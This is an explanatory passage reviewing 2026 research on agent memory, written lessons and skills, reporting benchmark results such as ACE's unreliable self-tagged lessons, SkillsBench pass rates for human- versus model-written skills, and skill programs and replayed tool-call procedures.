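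In one experiment, repeatedly rewriting a set of lessons made GPT-5.4 much worse at visual puzzles, even though the correct solutions were available every time. On 33 puzzles that it could solve without a memory in at least one of ten attempts, its average accuracy fell from 58.5% with no memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. It did much better when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, though still worse than with the original runs.

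The results change when the new tasks are less like the old ones. *Memory Transfer Learning*, a 2026 study of coding agents, found that general insights carried over between domains better than full runs did. In one case, an agent copied commands from a stored run, and the commands didn't work in the new setting. A full run seems to be the better example when a similar task comes up again, while a general insight seems better when only the overall approach carries over.

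### Lessons that sound right

The same system can write useful lessons in one run and harmful ones in another. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, ran ACE three times on the same AppWorld training tasks in different orders. The agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, scored 78.4 without lessons and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three sets of lessons. Sarukkai and colleagues saw the same kind of variation between pools of full runs, but it was much smaller.

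ACE has the model tag each lesson as helpful or harmful after using it, but these tags were a poor guide to whether a lesson helped. One lesson was to always give a non-empty answer when reporting a task complete, but many AppWorld tasks should be completed without an answer. With lessons like this in the prompt, the agent wrongly gave an answer on 69.0% of such tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The model had tagged this lesson as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

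Pham and colleagues measured the effect of lessons with a randomised experiment instead. They sorted each set into eight blocks of related lessons and included each block in a practice task with a probability of one half. The effect of block j is the difference in average score between tasks with and without it:

θ_j = E[y | z_j = 1] − E[y | z_j = 0]

Here y is the score and z_j is 1 if the prompt included the block. Because each task gets blocks at random, hard tasks can't make a block look bad the way they can make a retrieved run look bad under the usefulness score. The program keeps the blocks with a positive effect. It then tests these shortened sets, the full sets and no lessons at all on new practice tasks, and uses whichever scores best.

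Over 19 combinations of model, memory system and task, the average score was 54.1 without lessons, 55.5 with all of them and 66.9 with this method. Most of the gain came from writing three sets of lessons and testing them, since choosing the best full set, or none, reached 66.4. A builder using written lessons should probably start by making several versions and testing each against a prompt with no lessons. This requires practice tasks with a reliable evaluator.

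### Skills written by people and by models

A skill is a folder of instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts and worked examples, which an agent can open as needed. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skills on 87 professional tasks with 18 combinations of model and agent software. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. This somewhat overstates the benefit of skills, because the researchers had rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

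Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. The pass rate fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while human-written skills raised the same agents' pass rates by 18 to 25 points. Li and colleagues found that some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent effort on writing skills at the expense of the task, and some followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently.

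These agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, with no past runs to learn from. The result is therefore good evidence against asking a model to write down what it already knows, but weaker evidence against skills drawn from experience. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant benefit from model-written skills on 56 data-science tasks. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reported an improvement from skills its agent created, though a smaller one than from human-written skills.

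*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that pass rates fell when agents had to search a large collection for the right skills instead of being given them. The same problem arises as a pool of full runs grows, because the right example can't help if the search doesn't return it.

### Skills and procedures that run as programs

A model can ignore written advice, so some systems turn it into code. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs*, Liu, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave each skill a condition that triggers it and a change to make. For example, if the agent tries to submit an answer before it has read any sources, the program makes it search first. On web-search questions, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 31.2% in a plain ReAct loop, 20.5% with skills as text in the prompt and 51.0% with skills as programs. The programs also reduced the average cost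 per question from 4.95 cents to 4.18 cents. But on programming problems, skills as text scored 61.2%, compared with 54.5% for the plain loop, and skills as programs scored only slightly higher, at 63.4%.

For tasks that repeat exactly, a program can replay the whole procedure without a model. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent performs a task once, such as fetching the weather and adding it to a log. The program records the tool calls, substitutes placeholders for parts that change, such as the date, and repeats the calls on schedule. By the developers' figures, the recorded run uses 1,050 tokens and each ordinary run would use 500, so recording uses fewer tokens in total by the third run. Replay took 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.8 seconds for the agent.

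The drawback is that the recorded procedure can't take a different path when conditions change, and the program doesn't check whether the results still make sense. If the weather service started returning the wrong city, the log would fill with wrong entries. The developers' claim of 99% success rests mainly on repeating the same steps reliably, which doesn't guarantee the right result.

Most agent work repeats less exactly than that, and the savings are smaller. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) stored outlines of earlier plans and adapted them to similar tasks, which cut costs by about half while keeping 96.6% of the best achievable performance. *Activity Frames* (2026), which replays routines recorded from a computer screen, estimates a possible saving of 83.3% using a model based on token counts. In its one live comparison with an ordinary agent, the saving was about 14%.
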